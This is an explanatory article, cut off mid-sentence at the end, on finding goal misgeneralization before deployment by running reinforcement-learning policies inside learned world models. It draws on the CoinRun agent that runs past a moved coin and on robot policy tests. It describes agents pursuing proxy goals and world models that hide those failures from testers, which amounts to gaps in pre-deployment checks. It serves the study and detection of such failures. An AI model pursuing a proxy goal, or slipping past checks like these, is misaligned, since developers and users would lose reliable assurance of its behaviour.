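# Searching imagined rollouts for goal misgeneralization before deploying a policy

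## Proxy goals, policies and learned world models

CoinRun is a platform game that researchers use to study reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. The player's character starts at the left of a level, must get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin, which is the only reward in the game. A program generates the levels, so their layouts vary and an agent cannot do well by memorizing a few routes.

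Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels. The coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random accessible spot and ran the agents again without further training. The agents still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays capable in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the intended one. The failure becomes rarer when some training levels have the coin elsewhere.

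The CoinRun agent's training scores would not have warned a developer, because the agent got the coin in training. Only a level with the coin somewhere else could reveal the problem. A developer could look for such levels in a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what an agent would observe after each action, by running the agent inside the model, changing the conditions and watching where it goes. This might not have exposed the CoinRun agent before deployment, because the model could have failed in the same situation as the agent. A model trained only on levels with the coin at the wall might generate a coin there even when the developer had placed one elsewhere. The agent would then run past the developer's coin and still appear to succeed.

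### Goals and capabilities

A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn observations into actions. In CoinRun, it is a neural network that maps screen pixels to a probability for each possible move. The reward function assigns a number to each step of play, and the return is the sum of those numbers over an episode, with later rewards counting slightly less. The intended goal is what the designers meant the reward to encourage, which in CoinRun is getting the coin.

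"Move right" is a proxy goal, meaning that it calls for the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but not elsewhere. A distinguishing situation is a level in which pursuing the proxy goal scores clearly worse on the intended goal, and the CoinRun training set contained none. The reward therefore could not favour either goal during training, and Langosco and colleagues suggest that "move right" was easier to learn. The reward function was correct, so this failure differs from the more familiar one in which designers reward the wrong thing.

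A convenient measure of the damage is regret, the shortfall of a policy's return from the best return achievable in the same situation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it as

$$G^{R}(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^{R}(\pi';\theta)-V^{R}(\pi;\theta),$$

where $V^{R}(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in level $\theta$ under reward function $R$. In a training level of CoinRun, a policy that competently heads for the right-hand wall has a regret close to zero. Put the coin on a ledge off its path and the same policy earns nothing where a good one earns nearly 10.

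The same ambiguity arises outside games. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of an agent trained to predict whether computer code is correct. Even if every training label is right, the agent may learn to predict either correctness or what a human engineer would say. These predictions differ only on code that would fool the engineer.

An agent in a new setting can also have a capability failure, in which it does not act competently towards any goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) show both capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent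 skilfully followed that partner, collecting repeated penalties and scoring lower than it would have by acting at random.

Telling the failures apart by eye is easy in cases like these. For a general test, Langosco and colleagues adapt a method that Orseau and others published in 2018, which compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of states and actions in an episode. The trajectory may come from an "agent" that is optimizing some reward function $R$, or from a "device", an unoptimized policy $d$ that just maps observations to actions. The observer does not know which $R$ or which $d$, so each explanation averages over all the candidates, weighted by a prior $\eta$:

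$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

On this definition, a policy undergoes goal misgeneralization if it gets low reward in the test environment and the trajectories it produces there satisfy $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. The inequality means that a mixture of goal-directed agents explains the policy's behaviour better than a mixture of unoptimized policies. Bayes' rule then ranks the goals the policy might be pursuing, since $\eta_{\text{agt}}(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R)$.

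Langosco and colleagues did this calculation only in a 20 by 20 grid, with every accessible square as a candidate goal. Some of their trajectories went straight to the goal's old position. Others started somewhere unfamiliar and moved at random unless they crossed a memorized path. For the trajectories to the old position, the negative log-probability was 14.1 under the agent mixture and 30 under the device mixture (lower means more likely), so the test classed them as goal-directed with near certainty. For the random trajectories, it was 72 under the agent mixture and 69 under the device mixture, and the probability of an agent fell to about 7%. The researchers constructed these trajectories by hand to be clear cases, so the check is modest. They also concede that a useful prior over goals is hard to write down and that the sums soon become intractable in larger environments. For CoinRun,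 they relied on watching the policy's behavior.

The definition also does not specify what counts as low reward, as Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. This hardly matters in CoinRun, where an episode earns either 10 or nothing. In richer tasks, somebody has to choose a threshold. Regret does not determine that threshold because, as Marklund and colleagues argue, a policy can fall short of the best possible performance and still do more good than harm.

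Shah and colleagues' definition also requires that the agent still be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, meaning that a little extra tuning would get it to do the task well. Under their definition, an agent that had to start almost from scratch to learn to reach the moved coin would have a capability problem.

All this assumes that a policy's behaviour in unfamiliar settings is consistent enough to be described as pursuing a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in small mazes. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of a particular colour and shape, then offered each agent 276 different pairs of objects, for 100 episodes a pair, and recorded which object it reached first. For each agent they fitted a single score per object, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about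 90% of the pairs not used in the fitting. The training objective did not require this consistency. The mazes are deliberately simple, but if the finding holds more widely, a developer could learn a good deal about how a policy will behave in other rollouts from a fairly small number of well-chosen ones.

### Running a policy inside a world model

An imagined rollout of the CoinRun policy would start from a frame that the tester supplies, such as one from a level with the coin on a ledge halfway along. The policy picks an action based on that frame. The world model then generates the next frame from the action, the current frame and whatever it retains of earlier ones, without running the real game. The policy picks its next action from the generated frame, and the loop continues for as long as the tester wants or the predictions stay reliable. *RoboWorld* (2026), a system for evaluating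 robot policies, uses the same closed loop. The tester ends up with a short video of the policy's behavior and, with some models, a predicted reward for each step.

Each prediction builds on the one before, so small errors can grow. If a policy stumbles in an imagined rollout, it may only be reacting to garbled frames, so the tester learns little. It is much harder to attribute the behavior to prediction errors when the policy runs competently past a clearly visible coin.

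World models differ in what they predict, which determines whether a tester could see the coin at all. The Dreamer agents, from Danijar Hafner and others, reconstruct their observations. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes a version in which an encoder compresses each image into a code $z_t$ and a recurrent network keeps a memory $h_t$ of past codes and actions. The model predicts the next code from $h_t$ alone, so it can continue without real images. It uses $h_t$ and $z_t$ together to predict the reward, whether the episode continues, and the image. Training penalizes errors in the image, which encourages the code to retain what is on the screen even when it doesn't affect the reward, although a small coin accounts for few pixels. A person can also decode an imagined rollout into images and look at them.

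Dreamer's policy acts directly on $h_t$ and $z_t$ rather than on the decoded pictures, and it learns from imagined 16-step rollouts that start from situations in the agent's recorded experience. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) reports that a later version, Dreamer 4, learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft from recorded play alone. Its policy practised inside a two-billion-parameter world model and never in the game. At least in this case, behaviour learned in imagined rollouts carried over to the real environment.

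*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which turns past observations into a hidden state. From that state and a candidate action, it computes a reward and the next hidden state. From each hidden state, it also predicts a policy and a value, which is the return expected from there on. Schrittwieser and colleagues train MuZero to predict rewards, values and policies, not images, so the hidden state need not contain enough information to redraw the screen. This lets the model omit details it doesn't need for playing Go, but it looks like a handicap for finding a misgeneralized goal. If every coin in training lies at the end of the level, a hidden state that tracks only the distance to the end is enough to predict the reward, and the tester has no image that would show the coin is missing. MuZero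 can also be trained to predict future pixels. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that doing so made its model more faithful in experiments with two simple games.

The newest world models are large video models conditioned on actions. Earlier world models for robots often learned compressed dynamics from recordings of a specific task. According to *StressDream* (2026), recent ones are typically existing video generators trained further on footage paired with the robot's actions. A tester can inspect their output frame by frame, but it doesn't include a score, so in *RoboWorld* a separate vision-language model rates progress on the task from the generated video. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes a growing body of work that estimates real-world success rates from such closed-loop runs, given a starting observation and an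 instruction. These models can also work from a picture of an environment absent from their training data. *Genie* (2024), for example, generates varied trajectories from one image of an unfamiliar game. A tester could in principle edit such an image before the rollout begins, for instance by moving a coin.

### The agent's own model and a separate one

The source of a world model's training data matters as much as what the model predicts. An agent's own model learns from that agent's experience and is often part of the agent. Dreamer and MuZero both have models of this kind. In Dreamer, the world model and the policy learn side by side from the same store of replayed episodes. A separate model learns apart from the policy, from data that may be broader. For example, *Exploration-Driven Generative Interactive Environments* (2025) trained one version of its CoinRun model on recordings of a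 random agent and another on recordings of a trained agent.

A world model learned from the agent's own experience is liable to inherit the gaps in that experience. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) found that MuZero's model became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one that collected the model's training data. Training a world model separately on wider data removes its dependence on the agent's experience, but does not help with the coin if those data also come only from levels with the coin at the wall.

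The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin in 2022 had no explicit world model to search. Langosco and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimization, a model-free method that improves the policy directly from experience without learning to predict the environment. It is therefore a hypothetical question whether a world model trained on the agent's recorded episodes, or a separate one, would have shown the agent missing the coin.

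The agent's closest equivalent to a forecast was its critic, a network that estimates future return and guides the policy's training. The researchers compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. Checking the critic's estimates on a level with a moved coin would therefore have given a developer no warning of the misgeneralization.

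The critic and the policy learned different proxies for the coin, even though they trained on the same levels and shared an image-processing network. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, while the policy kept running and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there.

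## How a search through imagined rollouts works

A tester who runs a policy inside a world model gets one video per attempt. To find a wrong goal, the tester has to make many videos and choose scenes in which a wrong goal would show. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) tested policies for a two-armed robot inside Google's video generator Veo, which they had trained further on robot recordings. A search built on their procedure has six steps.

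1. Choose a starting scene. A situation that the policy normally handles well is best, because the tester can then trace a change in behaviour to a change in the scene. Choromanski and colleagues started from the first images of the robot's four cameras.
2. Change one factor and leave the rest alone. In the robot tests this meant adding a coloured cloth as a background, an unfamiliar soft toy as a distraction, or a new object for the robot to handle. In the last case the researchers also changed the instruction to name the new object.
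3. Run the policy in closed loop with the world model. Several runs per scene are better than one, since chance usually plays a part in both the policy and the model. The tester should run the unedited scene too, for comparison.
4. Score each rollout. In the robot tests, people watched the videos and marked each one as a success or a failure.
5. Use the scores to pick the next changes, and return to step 2. Choromanski and colleagues compared a fixed set of changes, so they could skip this step.
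6. Confirm what the search finds in the real environment or an exact simulator, meaning the programmed environment itself. The robot researchers rebuilt their edited scenes on a real table, as closely as they could.

The length of the rollouts limits what step 3 can reveal. The rollouts in the Veo tests lasted eight seconds, so a policy that first went wrong after half a minute would have passed.

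In step 5, the worst of a hundred noisy scores will usually make its scene look worse than it really is. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem when choosing test scenes for *WorldFailBench*, a benchmark that checks whether world models reproduce robots' failures. In exact simulators, they changed an object's position, orientation or size in small increments and ran the policy ten times at each setting. They kept pairs of neighbouring settings whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points, then measured those rates again with fresh random seeds, without reselecting the pairs. A tester searching a world model also needs to score the selected scenes again, with fresh random seeds, before starting step 6.

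### Choosing which scenes to try

The simplest search draws changes at random from a range that the tester sets. In CoinRun, this would work quickly if the range included the coin's position, because the agent skips most coins that are away from the end of the level. A search that changed only the enemies and scenery could run for weeks without exposing the problem, because the coin would stay at the wall. The tester doesn't need a theory about the proxy goal, but the range must include a change that reveals it, and the search wastes many rollouts when revealing scenes are rare.

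A tester who already suspects certain proxy goals can build a scene to test each one. For CoinRun, the list might contain the end wall and the direction "right", and the tester would build scenes that separate each of these from the coin. This takes few rollouts, but it only covers proxies that somebody has thought of. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent in mazes where it earned reward for opening chests and used up a key on each one. The training mazes held twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. A tester whose list covered only positions and colours would not have changed the ratio of keys to chests.

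Editing images from a text description makes such changes easier in environments that have no level editor. Choromanski and colleagues gave an image editor a picture from the robot's overhead camera and a description of the change, and a second model generated the other camera views. The tester has to know which change to ask for, and the editor has to leave everything else unchanged. A language model can help the tester choose. For their safety tests, the researchers used one to filter a pool of scenes, keeping those that contained a hazard and an ambiguous request, such as "pick up the bottle" when one of several bottles was unsafe.

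The world model also has to represent the edited image correctly. In a Dreamer-style model, an encoder trained only on coins next to walls might leave a coin on a ledge out of the model's internal state before the policy takes its first action. The tester can check by decoding that state back into an image. If the coin is missing, there is no point in running the rollout.

Selecting scenes by regret removes the need to guess the proxy. The search could keep the scenes with the highest regret and edit those further. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose this kind of selection for training, and they mention that world models could supply the levels. They assume that the available levels include distinguishing situations and that the reward still reliably favours the intended goal there. A tester would also need to estimate the best achievable return. This is easy in CoinRun, where the best return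 is nearly 10 for any coin the character can reach. In a messier task, the tester might use the best score that any available policy gets in the same scene, which would understate the regret if all those policies had the same flaw.

High regret can also have causes other than a wrong goal. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that regret-based training can end up selecting only levels where regret cannot fall any further, and learning then stalls. A tester's search could get stuck on such levels too. Suppose the path forks and the coin is out of sight down one branch. Any policy will sometimes choose the wrong branch and so have high regret compared with a policy that knew where the coin was.

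*StressDream* leaves the scene alone and searches over chance. It works with diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a video in many small steps. Once the starting observation and the robot's actions are fixed, the noise alone determines which of the possible futures the model generates. The tester describes a bad outcome in words, such as coffee beans spilling. A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, then scores how well the generated video $v$ matches the description $\ell$:

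$$C(v;\ell)=\log p(\text{yes}\mid v,\ell)-\log p(\text{no}\mid v,\ell).$$

The method repeatedly adjusts the noise to raise this score. A second term penalizes noise that no longer looks random, because such noise tends to produce implausible videos. *StressDream* acknowledges that the score can still rise without any meaningful change in what the video shows.

Steering therefore requires the tester to name the bad outcome in advance. The actions stay fixed, so steering explores what might follow from them, such as whether an open bag spills when a robot drops it from high up. That makes it better suited to finding risky actions than wrong goals. Steering the noise will not show where the CoinRun agent would go if the coin were moved, so a tester would have to combine it with a method that changes the scene.

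### Scoring a rollout

Suppose a search produces a video in which the CoinRun agent runs past a coin on a ledge and stops at the end wall. Different ways of scoring this video could give opposite results.

The world model's own reward prediction might be 10, because a reward predictor trained on the original levels could learn to predict a reward at the wall with or without a coin, as the CoinRun agent's critic did. It would then assign reward to the behaviour the tester is trying to catch.

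A hand-written rule that awards 10 points when the character touches the coin would give zero. An exact simulator can apply this rule directly because it stores the position of every object. A generated video contains only pixels, so the tester needs software that finds the character and the coin in each frame, including frames that the world model has drawn badly.

A person watching would see that the agent missed the coin but was running competently. However, people are slow, which matters when a search produces thousands of videos, and they don't always agree. When Zhang and colleagues asked two experts to label the kind of error in each failed robot attempt and the stage at which it happened, the experts agreed 92% of the time. A third person settled the disagreements.

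A vision-language model can judge far more videos, but its answer depends on the question. For the same video, it could correctly answer "yes" when asked whether the character reached the end of the level and "no" when asked whether it collected the coin. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, gave GPT-4o frames from robot videos and asked whether the robot had completed its task. It recognized 95% of the successes in simulator recordings and 81% in recordings of real robots, and it rarely mistook a failure for a success. None of those test videos came from a world model, so the result doesn't show how accurate the judge is when an object melts away halfway through.

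Zhang and colleagues used AI judges on generated videos. Two models labelled the outcomes of generated and reference runs and agreed on 90.1% of them, and a human expert decided the rest. In a sample of the cases where the models agreed, their label matched human judgement 97% of the time. People still classified the kind of failure, which is harder and is what matters here, because a tester looking for a wrong goal has to know why the policy failed.

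If the model predicts a high reward and the coin rule gives zero, the reward predictor may have learned a proxy from the same training levels as the policy. A tester could search for scenes in which the two scores differ.

### Telling a wrong goal from incompetence

A return of zero in CoinRun could mean that the agent ran past the coin or that it fell into a pit. Langosco and colleagues therefore recorded a capability failure when the agent died or got stuck without reaching the coin or the end, and goal misgeneralization when it missed the coin but reached the end.

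They also calculated how often an agent that ignored the coin completely would hit it by accident, by treating the coin as invisible. Their agents missed the coin somewhat less often than such an agent would, even when every training coin had been at the end of the level. The agents may therefore have been weakly drawn to the coin, which a tester who watched only a handful of rollouts would overlook.

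Reaching the end shows that the agent is competent, but not what it is pursuing. The tester can find out by moving or altering the suspected proxy and checking whether the agent follows it. The table lists the expected behaviour of four kinds of CoinRun agent when the coin sits on a ledge away from the agent's usual path. The first row is a control that shows whether the agent can get through the level at all.

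| Scene | Seeks the coin | Seeks the end wall | Moves right | Not competent in the changed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin at the end wall, as in training | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin, unless the layout is too hard |
| Coin on the ledge, solid end wall | Gets the coin | Runs to the wall | Runs to the wall | Dies or gets stuck |
| Coin on the ledge, permeable end wall | Gets the coin | Stops at the wall | Runs through the wall | Dies or gets stuck |

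The last row adapts a test in which Langosco and colleagues' agent ran through the wall, which suggested that its proxy was "move right". They could change the rule that makes walls solid because they had the real game. A tester with a world model can't do this by editing a picture, because a model trained only on solid walls will probably generate a solid wall. Tests inside a world model should therefore rely on changes that an image can show, such as an object's position or colour.

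One of Langosco and colleagues' maze experiments fits this requirement. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, excluding those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. One trip to the gem might be an accident, but repeated trips across different mazes are hard to explain as incompetence.

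The same approach would help diagnose a failure that Choromanski and colleagues saw in their videos. They instructed a robot to put an unfamiliar pink brush in a bowl, and it moved towards a familiar banana instead. A tester could move the banana and run the policy again. If the arm followed the banana, the robot would be pursuing the wrong object, whereas if it went to the banana's old position, it would be repeating a memorized movement.

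Researchers can also use a world model to help identify what to change in an agent's environment. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) added a reverse world model to a Dreamer agent. It predicts an earlier state from a later one and the action in between. They used it to generate pictures of the scene in which the agent would have taken the action a user wanted. They showed 70 people videos of agents failing at a coffee-making game after an object had moved, disappeared or become blocked, and asked them to pick the cause from 16 possible answers. Participants who also saw the generated pictures were right 65% of the time, compared with 27% for those who didn't.

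The researchers deliberately made these agents brittle by training them in unchanging layouts, so the causes of their failures were probably clearer than usual. The reverse model also learned from the same data as the agent, so it can show what the agent is used to but may not be able to generate a useful picture of a situation the agent never encountered.

### One CoinRun level, four outcomes

Suppose a tester takes a recorded frame from partway through a CoinRun level and paints a coin onto a ledge in the middle. The end wall is still off screen, so the world model has to generate it when the agent gets there. The tester then runs the policy in the world model and watches what the agent does.

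In the first case, the world model predicts the game accurately and the policy has learned to move right. The coin stays on the ledge while the agent jumps a pit, passes the coin and runs to a wall with nothing beside it. The search has found a real instance of goal misgeneralization. CoinRun is a program, so the tester can build the same level in the real game and confirm the behaviour within minutes.

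The second case has the same policy but a model trained only on levels with the coin at the end. In the rollout, the coin fades from the ledge as the agent runs by, and a new one appears beside the wall. The agent touches it and the model predicts a reward of 10. This is false reassurance, because the agent would have missed the coin in the real game. Quevedo and colleagues found a comparable bias when they added random noise to a robot policy's actions. At the lowest noise level, the policy succeeded in 9% of attempts in an exact simulator, but the world model's estimate was 50%.

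False reassurance is the most dangerous of the four outcomes because step 6 doesn't catch it. A tester who confirms only the failures will never replay this level in the real game. To reduce this risk, software could track the coin through the video and flag any rollout in which it moves, vanishes or multiplies. The tester could also replay a random sample of the apparent successes in the real game to estimate how often they are actually failures.

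In the third case, the policy does pursue coins. The agent jumps onto the ledge, but the coin vanishes just before contact, or the agent passes straight through it. With no coin left, the agent runs on to the end. The video ends as it did in the first case, and an automatic score would record a wrong goal. The agent's path shows that this is a false alarm, since an agent that ignores coins would have had no need to climb onto the ledge.

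Errors like these occur in generated robot videos. Quevedo and colleagues show an orange disappearing while a robot handles it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a robot in the reference run tries to pick up a cloth and drops it, but in the generated run it tries to grasp the basket. A tester who saw only the generated run would conclude that the robot had chosen the wrong target, when its problem was a weak grip. Replaying the scene corrects a false alarm. This takes little effort in CoinRun and considerably more when somebody has to set up a real robot.

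In the fourth case, the edited frame is too unusual for the model. The ledge smears into the background, the character flickers, and the agent jumps on the spot until it dies. The rollout is uninformative because the agent may be responding sensibly to an incoherent scene. The tester can use the unedited control to find the cause. If the control also breaks down, the model is poor at this part of the level. If only the edited version breaks down, the edit is probably the cause, and a smaller one might work.

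Unreadable rollouts are worth keeping along with the clean ones, because the policy may be most likely to fail in the scenes they depict. *GreenWAM* (2026) describes a robot system that predicts video and actions together. Its developers compared each prediction with what the robot then did in a simulator. In scenes with new backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights, the robot succeeded in 85% of the episodes with the most accurate predictions and in 27% of those with the least accurate. One system produced both the predictions and the actions, so the link between accuracy and success may be weaker for a separate world model. Where the link holds, scenes with unreadable rollouts belong near the top of the list for testing in the real environment.

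## What theory says about revealing situations and shared blind spots

A search through imagined rollouts can miss a wrong goal because it never tries a situation that reveals the goal, or because it tries one that the world model gets wrong. Mathematical results bear on both problems, but most are about training agents, so it takes some work to see what they imply for testing.

### Levels that can reveal a proxy goal

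Abdel Sadek and colleagues classify levels by asking what happens to an agent that pursues the proxy goal perfectly. Write $R$ for the reward function of the intended goal and $\tilde R$ for that of the proxy. A level $\theta$ is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal:

$$\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\tilde R}(\pi;\theta)\subseteq\arg\max_{\pi}V^{R}(\pi;\theta).$$

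A CoinRun level with the coin beside the end wall fits this description, at least approximately, because the quickest way to the wall also collects the coin. A level is $C$-distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls more than $C$ short of the best achievable return on the intended goal. If returns run from 0 to 1 and the coin sits on a ledge off the usual path, an agent that heads for the wall gets 0 and one that collects the coin gets nearly 1, so the level is $C$-distinguishing for almost any $C$ below 1.

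Because the definition requires only "at least one", a wall-seeking agent can look fine on a distinguishing level. Suppose two routes to the wall are equally fast and only one passes over the coin. The level counts as distinguishing, but the agent may happen to take the coin's route, so one clean run there proves little. Some levels also fall between the two classes. If an agent heading for the wall collects the coin a few steps later than it could have, it loses a little return through discounting, but less than $C$. Such a level makes a poor test, because ordinary clumsiness would reduce the return by as much.

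The classification also depends on the proxy. A yellow coin on a ledge separates "get the coin" from "reach the wall", but not from "touch something yellow".

### Why average return is not enough

Suppose a fraction $\alpha$ of the training levels are $C$-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing, with a larger fraction $\beta$ at deployment. Training rarely finds the best policy, so suppose it finds one whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training could find a policy that is optimal for the proxy at deployment but falls more than $\beta C$ short on the intended goal.

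The proof constructs such a policy, one that pursues the proxy in every level. This policy is also optimal for the intended goal in the non-distinguishing levels, so it loses return only in the distinguishing ones. It loses at most 1 there, the whole range of the return, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. At deployment, it loses more than $C$ in a fraction $\beta$ of the levels. For example, suppose the coin is off the path in 1% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels, with $C=0.9$. The policy's average return is within 0.01 of the best possible in training, but at deployment it loses more than 0.81 on average.

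This theorem shows that goal misgeneralization can happen, not that it will. It doesn't account for which goals are easier for neural networks to learn. In the researchers' maze experiments, though, ordinary training did produce policies that misgeneralized when levels that distinguish between the goals were rare enough.

The same arithmetic applies to a developer who tests a policy by its average score. On 1,000 levels like those in training, the policy in the example would fail about ten times, and the developer could easily attribute them to clumsy jumping. In the original CoinRun experiment, $\alpha$ was zero, so a larger sample of the same levels would not have helped.

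### Why worst-case regret is

Abdel Sadek and colleagues' second theorem covers training that minimizes a policy's worst-case regret across levels. If that regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest achievable, the policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible on every deployment distribution over the same levels, even if nobody knows what the proxy is.

A policy's regret on a mixture of levels is the average of its regrets on the individual levels, so it cannot exceed the regret on the worst one. If the policy can tell which level it is in, a single policy could play every level optimally, so the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level and every mixture of levels.

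If the search has found the level with the highest regret, its regret is an upper bound on the expected regret under any deployment mix of the same levels. If the search has only found a level whose regret is within $\eta$ of the highest, the bound is that level's regret plus $\eta$. A tester usually knows the worst level the search found but doesn't know $\eta$.

Even the best policy has some regret when it can't see everything relevant, such as which branch of a fork leads to the coin. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add this unavoidable regret to their bound. A tester should likewise look for regret above that amount.

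Regret is a better search target than low return because it compares the policy's return with what was achievable on the level. In CoinRun, a search for the lowest return could select a level where a solid barrier surrounds the coin. Every policy scores zero there, so the level reveals nothing about the policy's goal. Training against the lowest-return levels has the same weakness, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that it can leave goal misgeneralization in place when some levels offer little return to any policy.

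### What changes when a learned model supplies the levels

The guarantee covers a given set of levels. It assumes that distinguishing levels are available once somebody identifies them, and that the reward in those levels reliably favours the intended goal. Both assumptions are safe in a game whose code the developer controls. In a learned model, however, the available levels are the scenes the model can produce, and the reward may come from a network that the developer trained on ordinary levels.

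If the model always puts the coin beside the wall, a wall-seeking policy has almost no regret in any scene the model can produce. The theorem still holds, but only for those scenes, and the real game contains scenes the model can't produce.

An unreliable reward predictor can do more harm than a missing scene. Suppose the model correctly simulates a coin on a ledge, but its reward predictor predicts a reward of 10 for reaching the wall whether or not the coin is there. The wall-seeking agent gets 10, while an agent that climbs to the coin and stops gets nothing and has an estimated regret close to 10. A search using these estimates would pass the misgeneralized policy and flag the good one.

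Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that a reward function may be wrong in rare, distinguishing levels and leave that problem to future work.

### Four places where the model can fail

A world model can be wrong about a coin on a ledge in several ways, which affect a test differently. Errors can occur in the scenes it generates, in how it draws them, in what it predicts when the agent touches the coin, and in the reward it predicts.

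A tester can choose the first frame, but the model generates everything that appears later. If every training level ended with a coin beside a wall, the model will probably end new levels the same way. If it does, the tester will never see a level with the coin somewhere else beyond the first frame, however many rollouts they run. The tester can get around this by painting a coin into the first frame, provided the model can represent the painted frame.

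In a Dreamer-style model, drawing can go wrong in the encoder, which turns each frame into a code, or in the decoder, which turns the code back into a picture. The policy acts on the code, so if the encoder leaves out a coin on a ledge, the policy has no information about that coin in the real game either. The agent's imagined run to the wall therefore matches what it would really do. However, the decoded video shows an empty ledge, and a viewer has no reason to think that anything went wrong. If the tester decodes the first frame and finds the coin missing, that is already a useful result, because the policy can't steer towards something missing from its input.

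The decoder can also fail to draw the coin even when the code contains it. An agent that pursues coins would then appear to climb onto an empty ledge for no reason.

With a separate video model, the policy sees only the generated frames. If the model leaves out the coin, a coin-seeking policy would run to the wall as if it had the wrong goal. A wall-seeking policy would behave as it does in the real game, but the frames would again show no coin for it to miss.

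Theoretical work often sets these drawing failures aside. In *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models*, Rigter, Jiang and Posner (2023) assume that the encoder keeps enough information for some model of the code to predict the correct expected return of any policy under any reward function. This lets them attribute all remaining error to the predicted transitions. An encoder that drops the coin breaks the assumption, so their bounds would not cover that case.

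In training, the agent only touched coins beside a wall. When it touches one in the middle of a level, the model has to predict from unrelated examples whether the coin disappears, whether a reward arrives and whether the episode ends. Errors in these predictions do little to hide the mistake of a wall-seeking agent that runs along below the ledge, because that agent never touches the coin. They mainly cause false alarms about policies that do pursue the coin.

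A wrong reward prediction doesn't change the imagined video, so a person watching it or a rule that checks for contact with the coin can still catch the mistake. Neither check works when the encoder fails to represent the coin, because the coin is then missing from the video.

### From prediction errors to a wrong score

The simulation lemma relates errors in a model's one-step predictions to errors in the return it predicts for a policy. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 in work on exploration. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it for rewards between 0 and 1 per step and a discount factor $\gamma$. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the predicted reward, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest error in the predicted distribution over next states, measured by adding up the absolute differences in probability. For every policy $\pi$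 and starting state $s$,

$$|V^{\pi}_s-\hat V^{\pi}_s|\le\frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\hat V$ is the return in the model.

The proof starts with the errors in one step of a rollout. The model's immediate reward can be off by up to $\epsilon_R$. The model can also assign up to $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability to the wrong states, and each such mistake changes the return by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, the largest possible return. The same errors can occur on each later step, weighted by another factor of $\gamma$, and adding them up over all steps gives the bound.

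Small errors can add up to a large one over a long rollout. Take $\gamma=0.99$, so that the largest possible return is 100, and let the model predict rewards perfectly but send 1% of the probability to the wrong place at each step. The lemma allows an error of 99. Lobel and Parr show that this is too pessimistic, because it counts some probability as going astray more than once. Their bound is

$$|V^{\pi}_s-\hat V^{\pi}_s|\le\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\frac{1-\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon_T/2)},$$

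which gives about 50 in the same example. It can't be improved without further assumptions. They prove this with a world of two states, one that pays 1 at every step forever and one that pays nothing. The model wrongly lets the agent slip from the first into the second with a small probability at each step, and its error equals the bound exactly.

Both versions use the largest error over all states, so a single serious blind spot in the model makes them useless. If the model's predictions are completely wrong in one state, $\epsilon_T$ reaches its maximum of 2, and even the tighter bound allows an error of 99 out of a possible 100.

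A more informative version counts errors only where the policy goes. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives the difference in return as a sum along real trajectories:

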